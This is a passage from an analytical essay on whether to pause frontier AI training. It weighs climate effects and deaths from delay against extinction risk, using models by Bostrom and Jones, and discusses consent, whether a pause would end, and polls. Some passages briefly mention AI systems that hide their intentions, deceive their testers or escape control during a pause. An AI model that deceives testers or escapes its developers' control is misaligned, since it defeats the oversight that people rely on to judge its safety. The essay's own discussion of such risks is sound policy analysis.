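Against these emissions, the IEA estimated that AI applications companies have already tried could cut 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if they spread widely. For instance, better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's. The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring.

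How much AI helps with climate change depends almost entirely on adoption. The IEA warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal. A year later, its survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is still struggling to use AI tools.

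Savings can also shrink through rebound, when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper or easier. If passengers switch from trains to self-driving cars, smoother driving may not reduce emissions at all. The figure of 1,400 million tonnes does not include this effect.

The table shows the balance for 2035 in two cases. The high case uses the IEA's full savings and its central projection for data centres. In the low case, low adoption limits savings to a tenth of the IEA's figure, rebound cancels half of what remains, and data centres emit 500 million tonnes, the figure RiEnergia gives for rapid AI adoption. The adoption and rebound shares are invented for illustration.

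| Million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible savings | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Share adopted | 10% | 100% |
| Share of that lost to rebound | 50% | 0% |
| Actual savings | 70 | 1,400 |
| Data-centre emissions | 500 | 350 |
| Net effect | 430 more | 1,050 less |

The high case would cut today's fuel emissions by about 3%, and the low case would raise them by a little over 1%. With no rebound, companies would need to achieve a quarter of the possible savings to offset 350 million tonnes of data-centre emissions. If rebound cancelled half of what they saved, they would need to achieve half of the possible savings. Attributing all data-centre emissions to AI overstates AI's emissions, but the figures also leave out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

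The IEA now estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what final users consume, if the barriers to adoption fall. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. At the upper end, the extra demand could cancel out the savings, although growth has other benefits and the added energy need not come from fossil fuels. The agency expects energy policy and technology to matter far more than AI-driven growth.

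Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more hopeful in *Green and Intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut emissions from power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They compared this with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from data centres. Even the smallest cut combined with the highest data-centre emissions would leave a net cut of 1.6 billion tonnes.

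The estimate is larger partly because Stern and colleagues modelled how AI could speed up the adoption of low-carbon products, including better-tasting meat substitutes, as well as make existing equipment more efficient. That requires forecasting what people will choose to eat in 2035 and how much AI will have influenced the choice. People may keep buying beef even if a company designs an excellent substitute. The estimate is a plausible account of what AI could contribute if people and governments cooperate, but a poor basis for predicting how much harm a pause would do.

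### Which AI the savings come from

Even large savings would be a reason against a pause only if they depended on the AI that a pause would stop. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight prominent sources, including two chapters of an IEA report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and sustainability reports by Google and Microsoft. He recorded what kind of AI each claim concerned and the strongest evidence cited for it.

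Joshi classed 150 of the claims, or 97%, as concerning traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or read satellite images. Only four concerned general chatbots and similar consumer tools, and all four came from one 2023 Microsoft document. Of all the claims, just 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Google had long repeated a claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10%. Joshi traced it to a consulting firm's blog post that drew on the firm's "experience with clients".

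Joshi is a clean-energy advocate, and his publisher, Beyond Fossil Fuels, is a campaign group, so both have an interest in the result. Some of his choices also favour it. He classified narrow uses of generative AI as traditional, as well as 17 claims whose exact type was unclear. He gave every claim equal weight, so a minor improvement to a ship's route counts as much as a new kind of battery. He did not examine the modelling behind the largest estimates, but he published the full list of claims, so others can check his classifications.

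His sources also date from 2023 to 2025, before general models could run much of a research project. A similar list made now might include planning experiments for a battery company or drafting permit documents for a wind farm, since Claude does similar work for drug companies and could presumably do it in these fields too. But today's models can already do this, and a pause would leave them in use.

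The IEA's estimate supports the same conclusion and does not rely on campaigners. Its 1,400 million tonnes come from *existing* applications, which do not need a more capable model. A pause's size limits might stop some companies from retraining a large system, but most of these applications are small. David Rolnick, a researcher who helped found the group Climate Change AI, says that most climate-friendly AI has little in common with energy-intensive systems such as ChatGPT. "We can have the former without the latter," he wrote in a post that Joshi quotes.

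### What a pause would change

The main proposals for a pause would halt only training, so companies would go on running the power-hungry models they already have. Rolnick's point therefore gives less support to a pause than it would if a pause stopped those models and spared the useful ones. Şimşek explains in *Information is Physical* that running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, can become the main use of energy because it continues for the model's whole life and grows with the number of users. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that the IEA now sees AI's energy use shifting from training to inference.

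If training accounts for a third of AI's emissions, stopping all training would cut emissions by 11 to 27 million tonnes a year, based on de Vries-Gao's estimate for 2025. That is less than 0.1% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. Companies would probably use many of the training chips to serve customers instead, which would make the cut smaller.

A pause could have a larger indirect effect. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and the IEA says the pace of construction depends on what investors expect to earn. If investors no longer expected better models, some might stop funding new data centres. But a pause might also prevent developers from training large models that do the same work with less energy. For reducing AI's emissions, requiring clean power for data centres or limiting their construction would work better than a pause. Dotson reports that in his organisation's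 modelling, good policy lets clean energy meet most of the new American demand.

The possible loss from a pause is a delay to the breakthroughs that the IEA left out. Suppose that only future frontier models could discover a set of materials and processes that would eventually cut emissions by a billion tonnes a year, about 3% of today's total from burning fuel. If a one-year pause delayed every stage of their use by a year, the world would emit an extra billion tonnes in all.

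*The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), by the economist Daniel Bressler, estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100, mainly through heat. At that rate, the extra billion tonnes would kill about 225,000 people, while stopping all AI training for a year would save between 2,500 and 6,000. Bressler's main estimate assumes more than 4°C of warming by the end of the century. If governments cut emissions sharply, there would be roughly half as many deaths per tonne.

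The estimate of 225,000 deaths therefore rests on the assumptions most favorable to opponents of a pause. If waits for factories, permits and financing absorbed four fifths of the delay, the figure would fall to 45,000, and if existing models or narrow AI could find the same materials, it would fall to almost zero. No one has shown that saving a billion tonnes of emissions depends on the next generation of frontier models. But if it does, a delay would cause far more deaths than switching off the training runs would prevent.

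## Weighing deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

Opponents of a pause could be right about medicine and climate but wrong about their fourth premise, that the deaths from delay outweigh the risk a pause removes. A simple calculation shows how large that risk would have to be to outweigh those deaths.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If frontier AI were going to end all death, delaying it by a year would cause as many expected deaths as raising the risk of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If it would prevent only 5% of deaths, the delay would cause about three million deaths, equivalent to 0.04 points. The table shows how many percentage points a pause must take off the risk of extinction to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes.

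| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 6-month pause | 1-year pause | 10-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour opponents of a pause. The calculation counts only people alive today, and assumes that delaying training by a year would delay treatments by a full year and that new treatments would reach the whole world at once. It also gives all deaths equal weight. Most people who die of disease are old, and a cure might give them another ten years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would cut the figures to a quarter, unless AI also stopped ageing. Some omissions favour supporters of a pause, since the calculation ignores pain and disability, and any help AI might give against other threats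 to humanity.

By this calculation, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% should favour a one-year pause that cuts it to 4%, even if AI would end all death. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues similarly against sceptics who think a pause is justified only if the risk is above 50%. A pause that does nothing to reduce the risk should be opposed even by someone who puts that risk at 50%.

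### Counting people who do not exist yet

On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that every second of delay in settling that region loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

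But extinction would destroy far more than a delay would, including the grand future that accelerationists hope for. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. On this reasoning, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point, and deaths from a pause would carry very little weight.

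The person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by its effects on people who exist now, gives a less one-sided answer. If nobody alive today will live into the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of us, a harm Bostrom put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. If some of us might live long enough to benefit from a cure for ageing, speed matters more, because we have to stay alive until the cure arrives. People who hold this view have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

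Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work, doubts that even the impersonal view favours delay. He argues that if AI replaced humanity, it might build a civilisation full of minds whose lives were worth living. This is a fair challenge to a strict utilitarian who doesn't care which species has the good lives. It is weaker for anyone who values humanity in particular, and it gives no reason to expect that the replacements would be conscious, let alone happy. Barnett still accepts that the deaths of everyone alive would be a disaster.

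### Risky surgery

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the person-affecting view and worked it out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die of something, whereas critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

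(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few supporters of a pause want to give up AI's benefits forever, so a model of how long to wait is more useful. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying before the AI is launched, m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch, and p the risk that launching now would kill everyone. Let r be the rate at which safety research reduces p. Life expectancy after a successful launch is 1/m1.

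Waiting a little longer lets people live through that time and lowers the risk of the launch, but some of them die before it happens. Per year of waiting, the gain is 1 + rp/m1 years of life, and the loss is m0(1 − p)/m1. Setting the gain equal to the loss and rearranging gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix by using calculus to find the launch date with the highest life expectancy. If the risk starts at p0, his formula for the best wait is

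t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

which is exactly how long p0 takes to shrink to the threshold. With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and r at 0.1 a year, the threshold is 19.4%. The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety research.

| r, per year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | None |
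| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 3.5 months |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |

In the model, waiting is not worthwhile when safety research is very slow, because the deaths during the delay outweigh the reduction in risk. A short wait is enough when research is very fast, and the optimal wait is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. Even after a wait of nine and a half years, launching the AI still carries almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

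Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on what researchers could learn during it. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that they could learn a lot from today's, which amounts to saying that r has risen.

Bostrom similarly expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, when they can test that system and use it to help with the research. The first weeks or months might be extremely productive and the following year quite productive, after which progress would slow. His resulting advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it widely.

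This is nearly the reverse of the main pause proposals, which would stop training before anyone has such a system. It also assumes that developers can keep a dangerous system under control while they study it. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, this would be the most dangerous stage at which to pause.

Other changes to the model move the date, but not drastically. Someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before puts less weight on centuries of extra life, so with r at 0.1 the waits grow from 9.5 to 11.6 years and from 3.5 months to 2.4 years. (If life after AGI would be much better than life now, this discounting can shorten the wait instead.) Risk aversion also lengthens the wait, since few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor shortens it, because they have less to lose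 and less time to wait.

Better medicine developed without AGI would justify a longer wait for superintelligence, perhaps a much longer one. Bostrom suggests that if treatments were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of us would still be alive. Medical advances from narrow AI therefore weaken the case for hurrying towards superintelligence.

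### Consent, children and very long lives

Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they consent to the building of superintelligence, as a doctor would ask a patient before surgery. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that building it should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

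A rise in life expectancy is no substitute for consent. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper, although he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A pause also raises a problem of consent, because a majority that voted for one would impose it on dying people who would rather accept the risk. Still, unlike extinction, a decision to delay a launch can be reversed.

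Many people also care about their children and about whether humanity survives. Bostrom replies that people love their parents too, so a wish to protect the young may roughly cancel a wish to save the old. This reply does not address concern for people not yet born. When critics raised this online, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible one. He added that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations.

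He is right about government budgets, but even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the optimal delay in the model. Suppose r is 0.1 and the risk starts at 50%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, the optimal delay is about 20 years instead of nine and a half, and the risk at launch is about 7% instead of 19%.

Most of the argument for hurrying depends on the biggest assumption, that superintelligence would stop ageing and raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. Bostrom considers this figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He includes the 60-year case for readers who doubt that it would stop ageing, but applies it only to the choice between launching now and never launching. Using 60 years in the waiting rule, with r still at 0.1, lowers the launch threshold from 19%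 to under 7%. A starting risk of 20% then justifies waiting 11 years instead of a few months.

### What an economist would risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long society should run an AI that, in his simplest model, raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. He values a year of life in America at about six times what a person consumes in a year.

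The answer depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth fall off. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits fall off faster, as most economists assume, it should stop after four and a half years at most, with a total risk of 4% or less. Jones (2025) illustrates this in slides with the example that we don't need a fourth flat-screen TV. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all.

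A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start and adds the possibility that AI halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Higher numbers in the first column mean that the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves death rates |
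|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life raises the limit so much because additional years don't lose value the way additional luxuries do. In this model, a person wants the lowest total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. So accelerationists make a much stronger case when they promise cures than when they promise abundance, provided the cures would double life expectancy, which a few extra cancer drugs would not do.

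Opponents of a pause can't use these thresholds directly, because the model only compares using AI with doing without it. A society that would accept a 25% risk to get AI at all should still prefer to wait a year if that would cut the risk to 20%. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and then apply calculations like his. He also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, since survivors could rebuild in the second case.

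Spending on reducing the risk could also raise r, without delaying cures. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even with no weight given to future generations.

### Would a pause ever end?

All the calculations so far depend on how long the pause lasts, which its supporters may not be able to control. Barnett made this argument in the AI Pause Debate, a series of online essays in September 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

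Temporary pauses have sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Temporary halts to above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning also became lasting bans. But biologists soon lifted their 1970s halt on recombinant DNA experiments. Barnett thinks an AI pause would more likely last, as Germany's did, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. If a system is hiding its intentions, passing a test may be very weak evidence that it is safe.

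Barnett's other main argument partly weakens this one. Chips and training methods keep improving, so training a dangerous model becomes cheaper every year, and any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. He concludes that keeping up a pause for decades would probably require a global police state. If he is right, that is a strong reason not to attempt a pause, but also a reason to expect that a pause would break down long before it became permanent.

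In November 2026 Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that a permanent stop is unlikely, and another writer argued the opposite the same month. The precedents are inconclusive because none of the halted technologies had anything like AI's commercial value. Even an improbable permanent stop matters. By the calculation above, if AI would end all death, a 5% chance that a one-year pause turned into a 50-year one would add about two and a half years to the pause's expected length and more than triple the expected deaths from it.

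Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. If each generation of leaders is healthy and middle-aged, each will prefer to wait a few more decades. He considers a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work less dangerous in this respect, because it ends when a competitor catches up, while an international ban has no such limit.

He also warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes this, arguing that a successful pause now would make a second one easier, and that society can't halt AI at the exact moment it becomes dangerous because stopping takes time.

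### Middle courses

A conditional pause would start or end when developers or regulators observed a condition specified in advance. For example, it might begin when a model could do most AI research unaided and end when independent testers had failed to make it deceive them. Bostrom models a simple version in which developers keep testing a finished system, launch it soon if it passes, and wait if it keeps failing. In his model, this does better than any fixed launch date, even though the hypothetical tests can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

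The conditions for ending a pause are hard to choose. Requiring proof of safety could make the pause last forever, while an easy test would only reward companies for learning to pass it. An expiry date would help prevent an endless pause if lawmakers had to vote for any extension and explain what they expected to learn from the extra time.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another middle course in his 2023 response to Andreessen's manifesto. He called it d/acc, where the d stands mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, ahead of those that make attacks easier or concentrate power. Much of this would save lives whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous, so it avoids the conflict between safety and cures. But better vaccines or software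 might not stop a superintelligence that had already turned against people.

In January 2025 Buterin added that if stricter legal liability for AI companies proved insufficient, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from several international bodies. The time limit would reduce deaths from delay. But each year of the cut would do more harm than a year of a training pause, because it would also switch off many of the models doctors and scientists already use.

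### What people tell pollsters

US polls show wide support for slower AI progress in exchange for safety. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable.

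The questions behind these results offered a choice between speed and safety and did not mention lost cures. Respondents who chose "more slowly" may have pictured a delayed chatbot rather than a delayed cancer drug. Americans do seem to value medical AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, about two thirds said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. Someone could consistently give all three answers, since most pause proposals would leave narrow medical AI alone. All three surveys predate the OpenAI incident of summer 2026, and they covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the people whose consent Haggstrom thinks developers need.
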